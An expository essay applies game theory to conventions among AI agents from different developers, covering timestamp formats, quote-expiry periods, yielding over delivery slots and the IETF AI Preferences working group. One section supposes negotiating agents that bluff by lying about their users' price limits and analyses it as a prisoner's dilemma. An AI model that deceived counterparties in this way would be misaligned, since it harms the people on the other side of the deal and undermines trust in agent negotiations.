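# Pure Coordination and Distributive Conflict in Conventions for AI Agents

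## Conventions and the two games behind them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that acts for someone by doing things like requesting prices, booking travel, filling in forms and writing to other agents. The company that builds the agent, its developer, determines how it behaves through training, standing instructions and ordinary code. The agent deals with agents from other developers, and many of these interactions go well only if both sides follow the same rule. For example, two agents arranging a delivery have to write the time in a format both can read, and two agents trading need the same rule for when an offer expires.

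A shared rule of this kind is a convention, meaning a regularity that people or agents follow because they expect the others to follow it, even though another regularity could have served. Driving on the right is the standard example. A party is anyone whose interests depend on the choice of convention, including developers, businesses that deploy agents, users and website owners. Two parties are enough to show the structure, so this section considers two developers who each choose once and whose agents follow those choices in every later meeting.

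Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number representing how good an outcome is for one party. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), requires only that these numbers roughly indicate how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome is better for one party without being worse for another.

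An equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal. Lewis borrows an example from Rousseau in which hunters can catch rabbits separately and eat badly, or catch a stag together and eat well. If even one hunter deserts, they lose the stag. When all of them hunt rabbits, nobody gains by hunting a stag alone, so hunting rabbits is an equilibrium, even though everyone would be better off in the other equilibrium, where they hunt the stag together. Similarly, two developers can keep using an old message format they both dislike because neither gains by switching alone.

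### Timestamps and binding offers

Suppose developers A and B must each decide how their agents write timestamps. One format is a calendar string, with the year first and seconds last. The other is a count of seconds since the start of 1970. Both carry the same information, and both developers' engineers can produce either one. If the agents use different formats, one misreads or rejects the other's message. In the table, A chooses a row, B chooses a column, and A's payoff comes first.

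| | B: calendar string | B: count of seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **A: calendar string** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: count of seconds** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matches are Pareto-optimal equilibria, and neither developer cares which one comes about. This is pure coordination, in which every party is indifferent between several shared answers but loses from a mismatch. The stakes can be unequal. If either match were worth 10 to A and 1 to B, A would have more reason to worry about a mismatch but still no reason to favour one format.

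The second question is how long an agent's offer stays binding. When a selling agent quotes a price, the buying agent's developer wants the quote to hold for a long period, say three days, so that the agent can collect rival quotes and check with its user. The selling agent's developer wants a short period, say an hour, because stock and costs change while the quote stands. If the two agents follow different rules, the buying agent may accept on the second day an offer that the selling agent dropped on the first, and the trade fails.

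| | Seller's developer: long | Seller's developer: short |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's developer: long** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer's developer: short** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Here too both matches are equilibria and both are Pareto-optimal, so neither property helps to choose between them. But now the developers rank them in opposite orders. This is distributive conflict, in which every party prefers any of the shared answers to a mismatch but the parties disagree about which answer should prevail. The standard two-player version is called battle of the sexes, after a story R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told in 1957 about a man who prefers a prize fight and a woman who prefers the ballet, but who both want to spend the evening together. It is also called Bach or Stravinsky.

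The offer game has a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each developer chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Let q be the probability that the seller's developer chooses the long period. The buyer's developer then expects 3q from choosing long and 2(1 − q) from choosing short. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives q = 2/5. The seller's developer therefore picks the short period, its favourite, with probability 3/5. By the same calculation, the buyer's developer picks the long period, its own favourite, with probability 3/5.

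They match on long with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and on short with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25, so they match 48% of the time. They fail to match in the 36% of cases where each insists on its own favourite and in the 16% where each gives way to the other. Each developer expects 3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 that either would get if they both used the other's favourite every time.

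The same pattern holds for values other than 3 and 2. If a match is worth a to the developer whose favourite prevails and b to the other, with a larger than b, each picks its favourite with probability a/(a + b) and has an expected payoff of ab/(a + b), which is less than b. The chance of a match is 2ab/(a + b)². The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses values of 2 and 1, which give a match in four cases out of nine and an expected payoff of 2/3. The chance of a match falls as a grows relative to b, and with values of 9 and 1 it is only 18%.

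The mixed equilibrium is better read as describing two developers who have no particular reason to expect one answer rather than the other, since developers don't literally choose offer periods at random. Its one merit is that it treats them alike. A single coin toss that both can see would also treat them alike and would avoid the mismatches (game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium), but the developers would need some way to see the same toss.

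In both games, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and the payoffs determine how confident it must be. In the timestamp game, a developer should choose the calendar string if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. In the offer game, the buyer's developer should choose the long period if it is more than 40% confident that the seller's developer will, but should choose the short one only if it is more than 60% confident that the seller's developer will choose the short one. Each developer needs less confidence to choose the rule it prefers than to accept the one the other prefers. Lewis treats the required confidence as a measure of how difficult it is to coordinate on an equilibrium, and by that measure each offer rule is easier for one developer than for the other.

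### Lewis's definition

Lewis came to these games from a problem about language. Words seem to have their meanings by convention, yet W. V. Quine had objected that nobody could have convened to agree on a first language without already having one. Lewis answered that a convention needs a recurring problem and people whose expectations about each other match, but does not need an agreement. His example is Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. Residents developed a practice in which the original caller rang back and the other person waited. It would have worked almost as well if the person called, or the older of the two, had always rung back.

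In the version of Lewis's definition that most later writers discuss, a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if five things hold in every instance, and if it is common knowledge among them that they hold:

1. everyone follows the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
3. people's preferences over the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same;
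4. everyone wants all to follow it, so long as no more than one person fails to;
5. there is a rival regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would in the same way want all to follow if nearly all already did.

The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary, meaning that something else could have served in its place. Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone", so one developer using a private timestamp format does not end the convention for the others.

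Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may believe that nobody else knows. Once one student says it aloud, everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Similarly, ten developers who each learn of a convention by private email may not realize that the others know about it, while a single public specification makes it common knowledge among them.

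Lewis's account of common knowledge, as Coleman sets it out in *Lewis's Notion of a Convention*, requires a state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe holds, that gives everyone reason to think the others have reason to believe it holds, and that gives everyone reason to believe the fact in question. A specification on a site that all developers watch would meet all three conditions. Nobody can hold an infinite stack of beliefs, but nobody has to, because the higher steps ("they expect us to expect them to...") are reasons a developer could work out if needed, provided the developers credit each other with similar powers of reasoning. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because what people share in this way need not be knowledge, or even true.

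Lewis included this condition to rule out matches that rest on mistakes about the other side. Two developers might both use the calendar string because each wrongly believes that the other picked its format without thinking and will stick to it out of habit. Their agents would understand each other, but Lewis would still deny that the developers had a convention. Philosophers including Ken Binmore and Richard Moore think the condition is too strong. It probably is too strong for a developer deciding what to build, because confidence above the thresholds worked out earlier is enough reason to conform.

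When software acts, it is also unclear who holds the expectations. An agent can write timestamps out of something like habit, as an experienced driver keeps to the right. Coleman objects that on Lewis's account such driving would no longer count as following a convention, which seems arbitrary. For AI agents, the expectations usually belong to the developer, who chose the format and has expectations about other developers. This answer works less well when nobody chose the format and the agent writes times in the way that was most common in its training data.

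### How much conflict can a convention hold?

Lewis's central technical notion, the coordination equilibrium, covers both the timestamp game and the offer game. It is a combination of choices in which nobody would have been better off if any one party, themselves or someone else, had alone chosen differently. His examples sound like the timestamp game and unlike the offer game, because he repeatedly says "it matters little" where two people meet or which lane everyone drives in.

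When both developers choose the long period, the buyer's developer gets 3 and the seller's developer gets 2. If either one alone had chosen short, both would have got 0. The outcome is therefore a coordination equilibrium, and what Lewis calls a proper one, because each developer does strictly worse by deviating. The same is true when both choose the short period. Under the long rule, the seller's developer wishes that both had chosen short, but not that the buyer's developer alone had. Lewis's test considers only changes by one party at a time, and the conflict in the offer game appears only when both change together.

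Lewis therefore adds a second requirement, which he states using a scale from Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Games of pure conflict are at one end of the scale. Their payoffs sum to zero in every square, so one side's loss is the other's gain. Games of pure coordination, in which the parties' payoffs are equal in every square, are at the other end. All other games mix the two. Because the units are arbitrary, each party's payoffs can be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant before they are compared. The timestamp game in which a match is worth 10 to A and 1 to B is therefore still a game of pure coordination, since dividing A's payoffs by ten makes them equal to B's. No such adjustment can equalize the payoffs in the offer game, because it would have to reverse the order in which one developer ranks the two rules.

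(Schelling's "pure coordination" is a little wider than the timestamp case. It includes games in which both parties prefer the same answer, such as 2, 2 for one match and 1, 1 for the other. There the developers are not indifferent, but they have nothing to argue about either.)

Lewis wants his coordination problems to lie at or near the coordination end. He requires that coincidence of interest predominate, meaning that the differences between the parties' payoffs within any one square must be small compared with some of the differences between squares. One example is a version of the meeting problem with three places. Meeting at the first gives the two people 1.5 and 1, the second gives them 1.2 each, and the third gives them 1 and 1.5. They rank the places in opposite orders, but Lewis still accepts the case because the largest gap within a square is 0.5, while the largest gap between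 squares is 1.5.

In the offer game the corresponding figures are 1 and 3, the same ratio, so if Lewis's meeting problem qualifies, the question of how long an offer binds does too. Lewis makes much the same point about languages, where a man may prefer his ancestors' language to their conquerors' language. He writes that "Different coordination equilibria do not have to be equally good", but they do have to be good enough that each person will do his part if the others do.

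The third condition of the definition, however, requires the players to have roughly the same preferences over all combinations of actions. Coleman takes this to mean that the situation must be at least approximately a game of pure coordination, and he explains the condition's purpose with a game in which one player can gain by deceiving the other. The deceiver leads the other player to expect one action, counts on that player to hedge against the worst outcomes, and then takes a different action with a higher payoff. Deceit of this kind would fail in the offer game because every mismatch has a payoff of zero, so a developer that announced one period and built in another would only hurt itself.

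So Lewis allows some distributive conflict, and he doesn't say how much is too much. If the payoffs change to 10, 1 and 1, 10, both matches are still proper coordination equilibria, but the gap within a square is now 9, compared with a largest gap of 10, and it would be odd to say that common interest predominates. The rule is also harder to sustain, because the developer that gets 1 from it should follow it only if it is more than 91% confident that the other developer will, compared with 60% in the original game. The amount of conflict can also vary between versions of the same problem. Lewis treats the broken telephone call as a case where it matters little who rings back, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention supposes that each person would rather the other paid for the call, and so assigns payoffs of 1 to the one who rings and 2 to the one who waits.

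Other philosophers would drop the restriction. Under Peter Vanderschraaf's 1998 definition, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge, a strict equilibrium is a convention if it is common knowledge that everyone follows it and that they would have followed a different one if their beliefs about each other had been different. An equilibrium is strict if anyone who deviates alone does worse. Both offer rules qualify, however far apart the payoffs are.

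Some rules that Lewis excludes count as conventions in Vanderschraaf's sense. Suppose two agents want the same delivery slot, and each developer decides whether its agent yields or presses on. If both agents yield, they share the slot and each developer gets 3. If only one yields, its developer gets 2 and the other gets 4. If both press on, both developers get 0. This is the game of Chicken, and "the agent that asked first presses on, the other yields" could serve as a convention in Vanderschraaf's sense. It is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because the developer whose agent yields would get 3 instead of 2 if the other agent alone switched to yielding.

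An earlier definition, from Vanderschraaf's *Convention as correlated equilibrium* (1995), separates these cases by requiring that every party want its intended action to be common knowledge. The offer game meets this condition, because a developer wants the other to know its plan whether it means to use the long period or has decided to give way. In Chicken, the condition fails for the side that yields, which would rather the other expected it to press on.

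The wider definition is more useful for settling the offer question because it separates whether a rule can last from whether it suits everyone. Once in place, the long-period rule holds without enforcement. The seller's developer follows it because a payoff of 2 is better than 0, so its compliance is no evidence that it would have chosen the rule.

Both games give developers a reason to want a shared answer. With timestamps, the developers care only about matching, so any format that stands out enough for each to expect the other to use it (a focal point) will do. If A announces the calendar string first, that helps B. In the buyer-seller game, there is also the question of whose preferred answer should be shared. If the buyer's developer builds in the long period first and announces that it will not change, the seller's developer has to choose between a payoff of 2 for matching and 0 for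 not matching. The buyer's developer has helped the agents match, but it has also taken the one disputed unit of payoff for itself.

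## How to tell which kind of question it is

In the timestamp and offer games, the payoffs were given. A developer with a new question about agent behaviour has to work them out before it can tell which game it is in. Published definitions can be combined into a procedure for doing this, although none of the works cited here sets out the whole of it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines pure coordination and also distributive conflict, which it calls a bargaining problem, where the players have conflicting preferences over several Pareto-optimal equilibria. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the order that payoffs must have in each of six standard games, and *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (McAdams, 2008) explains several of the same games to lawyers. The practice of comparing every answer with what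 a party gets without agreement goes back to John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining.

### Writing the question as a game

"How should agents handle quotes?" is too broad to classify as pure coordination or distributive conflict because it doesn't specify the possible answers. "Does a quote bind for an hour or for three days?" can be classified, because no agent can follow both answers for the same quote. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, which restates Lewis's account, likewise requires each agent's possible actions to be mutually exclusive. If agents can follow both answers at once, for example by sending every time of day in both formats, the developers don't have to choose.

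Knowing the topic is rarely enough to tell which game the parties are in. Cobben and colleagues asked a language model which of their six games could fit each of 604 AI risks involving several actors, and it matched each risk to 3.01 games on average. That figure overstates the ambiguity because they had told the model to be generous. The model then turned the risks into concrete stories that spelled out who would gain and lose from each combination of choices. Two members of the research team read 30 of these stories without seeing any payoffs and gave the same label to 26. Real cases would be harder to label, since each story had been filtered for fit with one particular game, and the agreement is no evidence that anyone's estimates of real payoffs are right. But it suggests that people can recognise the game once they know what each party wants.

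McAdams shows that changing the evidence in the prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a different game. In the standard version, a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither confessed. If any alibi will free them as long as they both give it, they face pure coordination. If they can defeat a conspiracy charge only by agreeing on which of them committed the crime alone, they face a battle of the sexes. If both will go free when both stay silent, neither wants to confess unless the other does, which makes it a stag hunt. McAdams lists several legal scholars and a federal judge who told the stag hunt version and called it the prisoner's dilemma. It is safer to write down the payoffs before naming the game.

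The next step is to list the parties, including people who have no say in the choice, such as the users the agents act for. A group should count as one party only if its members rank the answers the same way. For the offer question, "businesses" should not be a single party, since some mostly buy and others mostly sell.

Each party then needs a number for each shared answer and one for its fallback, what it gets if no shared convention is reached. Only the order of these numbers matters for sorting the question. The program Cobben and colleagues used to check their scenarios ignores how far apart payoffs are when comparing them. For the seller's developer, it is enough to know that it likes the short period best, the long period second and a failed trade least.

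How much each party stands to gain or lose matters for judging how serious a dispute is. Engineers can estimate the cost of switching from one answer to another. Sales records show how much revenue a party loses when quotes expire too early or tie up stock for too long. Contracts and law determine who is liable when an agent accepts a quote that the seller cannot honour. Some parties state their values publicly, and a few reveal them through their actions. For example, a developer that has delayed a standard for a year to get its preferred wording presumably thinks the wording is worth at least what it lost by waiting.

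Conduct is better evidence than statements, because a party that hopes to get its way has a reason to exaggerate. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, face a similar problem in designing an arbitrator. They limit their theory to private information that others can check afterward, such as a forecast of market conditions, and exclude things like a person's satisfaction from owning a work of art. A developer's claim about lost sales is likewise easier to check than its claim that a rule offends its principles.

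The fallback is usually the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what the parties would do next. When two agents fail to trade, the user might give up, call the seller or go to a rival. These outcomes have different values, which can change how the question should be classified.

### Three questions and five classes

With the payoffs written down, the sorting takes three questions:

1. Does anyone lose if agents follow different answers?
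2. Does every party prefer the other side's answer to its own fallback?
3. If all agents switched from one answer to another at no cost, would anyone object?

| Does a mismatch hurt anyone? | Does the other side's answer beat the fallback for everyone? | Would anyone object to a free switch by all? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | No shared answer needed |
| Yes | No | – | No common interest in a shared rule |
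| Yes | Yes | Nobody, in either direction | Pure coordination |
| Yes | Yes | Someone in one direction, nobody in the other | One answer that all prefer |
| Yes | Yes | Someone in each direction | Distributive conflict |

Nobody is hurt if two agents keep their private notes in different formats, so developers don't need to standardize them. The same goes for message formats when reliable software translates between them.

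When there are several possible answers, any answer that leaves some party worse off than its fallback should come off the list, because that party will walk away from it. The parties lack a common interest in a shared rule only if no answers remain. If exactly one remains, they share an interest in it, even though some party may have preferred an answer that was removed.

In the last question, all the agents switch together because the conflict over the offer period does not show when only one developer changes. The switch is free so that the cost of rewriting software is not mistaken for a preference for one rule. Such costs are real, but they should be counted separately because they arise once, while the parties live with the rule for years. The question also has to be asked in both directions. If everyone would accept a move from the old format to the new one and somebody would object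 to the reverse, everyone prefers the new format, or at least nobody opposes it.

None of this tests whether a rule will last. That depends on whether any party would gain by breaking the rule while the others kept it. Nobody would in the timestamp and offer games, but the bluffing example will show that parties can agree on the best rule and still all have reason to break it.

The line between pure coordination and distributive conflict is also less sharp than the table suggests. McAdams reports that two players with two options each can face 78 strategically distinct games if they are never indifferent between outcomes. The political scientist Katharina Holzinger counted five kinds of battle of the sexes among these. Pure coordination cannot be one of the 78, because it depends on the players being indifferent. Exact indifference must be rare between real companies, since one engineering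 team will always find one format slightly more pleasant. For practical purposes, a party is indifferent if it would spend nothing to get its way, and any stronger preference needs to be measured.

### Measuring how much is in dispute

The share in dispute is the part of a party's gain from matching that depends on which answer prevails:

share in dispute = (favourite − other answer) / (favourite − fallback)

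In the offer game, this share is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3 for both the buyer's developer and the seller's developer. Each therefore gets at least two-thirds of what it could gain from a shared rule, whichever rule they adopt. If there are more than two answers, the least attractive one still on the list takes the place of "other answer".

The share is 0 in pure coordination, 1 when the other side's answer is no better than the fallback, and above 1 when that answer is worse than the fallback. Changing only the fallback also changes the share. Suppose the buying agent's user telephones the seller when the agents fail to trade, so the buyer's developer still earns 1. The developer's preference between the two periods hasn't changed, but its share in dispute is now (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. A party that can manage well without a shared rule has proportionally more to gain from holding out for the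 rule it prefers.

This measure doesn't require comparing payoffs between parties, because multiplying all of one party's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, leaves its share unchanged. The share also determines how confident a party must be before it should give way. If every mismatch leaves the party at its fallback, and its share in dispute is d, it should build in the other side's answer only if it thinks the other side will build in that answer too with probability above 1/(2 − d). With d = 1/3 that is 60%, the figure for the offer game. With d = 1/2 it is 67%, and as d approaches 1 the party needs to be nearly certain.

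Parties to the same question can have very different shares of their gain in dispute. Stastny and colleagues describe an extreme game whose two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). If a mismatch gives both players 0, the first player has 14/15 of its gain in dispute and the second has only 1/11. The second player prefers the second equilibrium but has little reason to fight for it. In another of their games, the payoffs for matching are (4, 1) and (2, 2), so each player has half its gain in dispute, even though the first stands to lose 2 units and the second only 1.

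The share therefore cannot show whether a dispute is about a thousand dollars or a million, or who has more of it at stake. A second measure can, if the payoffs are in a common unit. Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) splits every outcome into a part in which the players' interests coincide and a part in which they are opposed. If the payoffs are a and b, the split is

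(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

The common part is the average of the two payoffs, which both sides receive. The opposed part is half the difference between the payoffs, which one side gains and the other loses. In the offer game, the long period gives each developer a common part of 2.5, plus an opposed part of 0.5 for the buyer's developer and −0.5 for the seller's. The short period has the same common part but reverses the signs of the opposed part. Both rules therefore give the developers the same total payoff, and choosing between them only moves payoff from one developer to the other.

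In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers in a beach town choose each day between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they divide the customers equally if they go to the same place. When both go to the beach, they make $300 and $100. That is a common part of $200 each, plus an opposed part of $100 that the first seller gains and the second loses. If the second seller moves to the airport, they make $600 and $80, so the common part rises to $340 each and the opposed part to $260. The second seller gains $140 from the change in the common part but loses $160 from the change in the opposed part, and so might resist the move even though it raises the sellers' total from $400 to $680.

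Whether a question involves a dispute depends on how much the opposed part changes between answers, not on how large it is. In the version of the timestamp game where a match is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, both formats have a common part of 5.5 and an opposed part of 4.5. A does better than B by the same amount with either format, so the opposed part changes by 0. In the offer game, it changes by 1 for each developer, from 0.5 to −0.5 or the reverse.

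Kalai and Kalai assume that payoffs are in money and that a dollar is worth the same to both players at every level. Without a common unit, the numbers mean little. If an analyst records the payoffs of the buyer's developer in units a tenth the size, the long period becomes 30 and 2 and appears to have an opposed part of 14, though nothing about the developers has changed. Cobben and colleagues get a common scale by using symmetric games, in which each player would have the other's payoffs if they traded places. Games between companies with different businesses are seldom symmetric. If the companies can state their payoffs in dollars, the split is worth computing. Otherwise, the share in dispute is the safer measure.

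### Four questions about agents, sorted

The payoffs in this table are illustrative. A's payoff comes first, and in the offer question A is the buyer's developer.

| Question | One answer | Rival answer | Fallback | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do agents write timestamps? | Calendar string: 1, 1 | Count of seconds: 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Pure coordination |
| How long does an offer bind? | Long: 3, 2 | Short: 2, 3 | 0, 0 | Distributive conflict |
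| Which agent yields? | A's: 2, 4 | B's: 4, 2 | 0, 0 | Distributive conflict |
| May a negotiating agent bluff? | No: 3, 3 | Yes: 1, 1 | 1, 1 | One answer that all prefer |

With timestamps, a mismatch hurts both developers, matching on either format is better for both, and neither would object to switching if it were free. Suppose A has already built the calendar string into its products and would have to spend 0.4 to switch, where a year of matching is worth 1. Over the first year, A gets 1 from its own format and 0.6 from the other, so its share in dispute is 0.4, slightly more than in the offer game. Over ten years, it gets 10 or 9.6, and the share falls to 0.04. A still has a grievance about who pays for the switch, but it has little interest in which format is chosen.

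The offer question takes more estimating. Suppose the unit is $1,000 for every thousand quotes. The buyer's developer might find in its records that it earns $3,000 in fees when its agent has three days to compare quotes and $2,000 when the agent has an hour. The seller's developer might find that it earns $3,000 when quotes stand for an hour and $2,000 when they stand for three days, because setting stock aside costs $1,000. If the agents assume different periods, the trade fails and neither developer earns anything. Both developers prefer either period to a mismatch, but each would object to switching away from the period it prefers.

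A better fallback could change the result. If the buyer's developer could get 2.5 by sending its users to sellers who post fixed prices, it would prefer that to the short period, which gives it only 2. That would rule out the short period. The long period would remain, because it gives the buyer's developer 3 and the seller's developer 2 instead of 0. The seller's developer would still prefer the short period, but it could no longer expect the buyer's developer to adopt it.

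Whether the yielding question is one of pure coordination or distributive conflict depends heavily on its wording. The question comes from the earlier game of Chicken over a delivery slot, where a developer gets 4 if only its agent presses on, 2 if only its agent yields, 3 if both yield and 0 if both press on. If the possible answers are "A's agent always yields" and "B's agent always yields", and both agents would press on without a rule, the developers are in distributive conflict. Each has (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = 1/2 of its gain in dispute. If both agents yielded and shared the slot, each developer would get 3, but this cannot last as a convention because either developer could get 4 by having its agent press on.

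The result depends heavily on the assumption that both agents would press on. Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, and with these payoffs each agent presses on a third of the time. A developer then expects 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 2⅔ if its agent yields, and the same, 4 × 2/3, if its agent presses on. If that is what would happen without a rule, neither developer would accept a rule under which its own agent always yields, since it would then get only 2. Both answers are therefore ruled out, and the developers have no common interest in either.

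Rules that refer to circumstances instead of names avoid this. Under "the agent that asked first gets the slot", an agent that is first half the time gets its developer an average of 3, which is more than the 2⅔ from the mixed equilibrium or the 0 from both agents pressing on. "The agent that asked last gets the slot" gives the same average, so the choice between the two rules is pure coordination, but only while the agents are equally fast. If A has better servers and its agent asks first 80% of the time, "first" is worth 3.6 to A and 2.4 to B, and "last" is worth the reverse. If both agents would press on without a rule, the choice becomes a distributive conflict. If they would play the mixed equilibrium instead, each rule leaves one developer with less than 2⅔, so the developers have no common interest in adopting either.

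Bluffing is harder to classify. Suppose A's and B's agents regularly negotiate with each other, and the question is whether an agent may lie about the highest price its user will pay or the lowest its user will accept.

| | B: no bluffing | B: bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| **A: no bluffing** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: bluffing** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

When only one agent bluffs, it captures most of the gain from the trade at the honest side's expense. When both bluff, they miss many deals that would have suited both users. Both developers prefer a shared ban on bluffing to their fallback, and neither would object if all agents stopped bluffing at once. But each developer does better by bluffing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A ban would therefore need enforcement or some other change to the payoffs, and it is not a convention in the sense of a rule that people follow just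 because they expect others to.

The change can be small. McAdams points out that the prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt only in whether a player does slightly better or slightly worse by exploiting a cooperative partner. If customers who catch an agent bluffing take some of their business elsewhere, and this cuts the lone bluffer's payoff from 4 to 2.9, an honest developer no longer gains by starting to bluff. The ban can then hold by itself if each developer trusts the other to keep it.

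The ban on bluffing also may not appeal to both sides. Suppose A's agent bluffs much better than B's, so that A gets 3.5 and B gets 0.5 when both bluff. A then prefers its fallback to the ban, while B still wants the ban, so the two have no common interest in a shared rule.

Two developers who both want honesty may still disagree about what it requires. McAdams describes a model by Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast in which two countries want to keep tariffs low but disagree about what else their bargain rules out. For example, they may disagree about health laws that happen to keep out imports. Each country prefers its own definition of cooperation. If they try to cooperate under different definitions, they do no better than if neither had cooperated, and each sees the other as a cheat. Developers could face the same problem if one thinks a ban on lying covers only lies about prices and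 the other thinks it also covers inventing a rival bidder. Their prisoner's dilemma then includes a battle of the sexes over the definition, which they have to settle before they can enforce anything.

### Adding users as a party

Users have payoffs in these games, but only the developers' choices determine whether the agents match. A prediction of what two developers will do can therefore leave users out, except where they affect the developers' revenue or liability, but a judgment about whether a choice is harmless has to include them.

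In the offer game, suppose the buying agent's users get 4 from the long period, 1 from the short one and 0 from a failed trade. Adding them changes the dispute but not the game's class. Kalai and Kalai note that their split works for any number of players, although the two-player bargaining solution they build on it does not. The common part is the average payoff over all the parties, and each party's opposed part is its distance from that average. The long period has a common part of 3, with opposed parts of 0 for the buyer's developer, −1 for the seller's developer and +1 for the users. The short period has a common part of 2, and the opposed parts of the seller's developer and the users change sign. When only the two developers were counted, the choice of period just moved payoff from one to the other. With the users included, the long period also produces a larger total, and the most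 opposed interests are those of the seller's developer and the users. The buyer's developer still prefers the long period, but its payoff equals the average in both cases.

Users' preferences can change the class of the timestamp game. If agents copy their timestamps into receipts, users who read the receipts will prefer "2026-10-07 14:30:00" to a ten-digit number. Suppose the calendar string is worth 2 to these users, the count of seconds 1 and a failed message 0. The developers remain indifferent, so nobody would object to a switch to the calendar string, but these users would object to a switch away from it. The question has moved from pure coordination to the class with one answer that all prefer.

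Now suppose the calendar string also includes the difference between local and universal time, which roughly reveals the user's location. A second group of users cares more about hiding its location than about readable receipts, so its payoffs are 1 for the calendar string and 2 for the count of seconds. Each group has half its gain in dispute and would object to the other's format, so the question is now one of distributive conflict, even though neither developer has anything in dispute. If the developers considered only their own payoffs, they would call it pure coordination and choose a format arbitrarily.

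## When a technical question hides a dispute: publishers' preferences about AI use

The three sorting questions lead to the right classification only if whoever asks them has identified the right question and the right parties, and has honest accounts of the payoffs. Four mistakes are common, and each tends to leave a sign.

### Four ways to misclassify a question

People often bundle two questions into one. Suppose the developers in the offer game negotiate a single "quote standard" that covers both how agents write an expiry time and how long a quote binds. The buyer's developer proposes the calendar string with the three-day period, and the seller's developer proposes the count of seconds with the one-hour period. Adding up the payoffs from the two earlier games, the buyer's proposal is worth 4 to the buyer's developer and 3 to the seller's. The seller's proposal reverses these payoffs,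 and failure leaves both with 0. A quarter of each developer's gain seems to be in dispute, and they may spend months on timestamps that neither cares about. If they took the questions separately, a third of the gain from the offer period would be in dispute and none of the gain from timestamps. If swapping one component between the rival proposals would change nobody's vote, that is a sign that the proposals bundle separate questions.

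Another mistake is to list only the parties who took part in drafting the convention. When outsiders object late to an effect the drafters never discussed, it usually means that the payoff table leaves out an affected party, even if the objection looks like a procedural nuisance.

Besides exaggerating their losses, some parties present a commercial preference as an engineering one, because technical arguments carry more weight in a technical committee. One sign of this is that a party's reasons change while its conclusion stays the same. If the seller's developer objects that three-day quotes overload its database, and then, once someone fixes the database, objects that they confuse customers, it probably has a reason it hasn't given. This is weak evidence, since an honest party can have several reasons. A better check is to offer a version that fully meets the stated objection and see whether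 the party accepts it.

Finally, a party that was indifferent between conventions can come to prefer one because it has invested in it, as happened with the developer that had already built the calendar string into its products. The sign of this is that each party favours whatever it has already deployed. Delay makes the problem worse because more parties invest in the meantime.

### One working group, two tasks

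The work of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a good place to look for all four problems. The IETF writes many of the internet's technical standards and decides by "rough consensus" instead of by vote. Websites have long used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, which pages they may fetch. But robots.txt has no standard way for a publisher to say that a crawler may fetch an article for a search engine but not to train a language model. In January 2025 the IETF chartered the AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) to provide one.

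Under the charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the group must write a vocabulary of preferences "independent of how those preferences are associated with content" and separately specify ways of attaching them to content. It must also say how to reconcile conflicting statements, but enforcement is out of scope.

For attachment, the group took up a draft by Gary Illyes of Google and Martin Thomson of Mozilla. The IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) proposes that a site add a "Content-Usage" line to robots.txt, optionally naming a part of the site, followed by a preference such as "train-ai=n". A server could also send the preference in a header, a line of information that accompanies each page. If a site uses only the header and a crawler reads only robots.txt, the crawler misses the preference. This mismatch hurts both a publisher that wants crawlers to read its preferences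 and a company that wants to read them. Before anyone has written code, neither has much reason to care where the preference goes, so choosing a location is close to pure coordination.

The vocabulary determines which preferences a site can state. It could cover training, inclusion in search results, and what a trained model does with a page it has just fetched. Engineers call the last of these inference, or grounding or retrieval-augmented generation when the page supplies the facts for an answer. Publishers that lose readers to AI summaries would like to be able to refuse this use, while companies that sell the summaries would rather the vocabulary had no term for it.

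Both drafts had the same start and the same deadline. At a meeting in Brussels in April 2025, participants agreed to begin with a very simple vocabulary and the two ways of attaching it, and the group soon adopted a draft for each task. The IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025), published that June, was optimistic that both could go forward for publication in August or soon after, partly because content providers and AI vendors, despite their different interests, "have a shared interest in improving communication about AI preferences". That is true of both tasks, but players in battle of the sexes also share an interest in communicating, so it doesn't show that the parties will agree on which preferences anyone may express.

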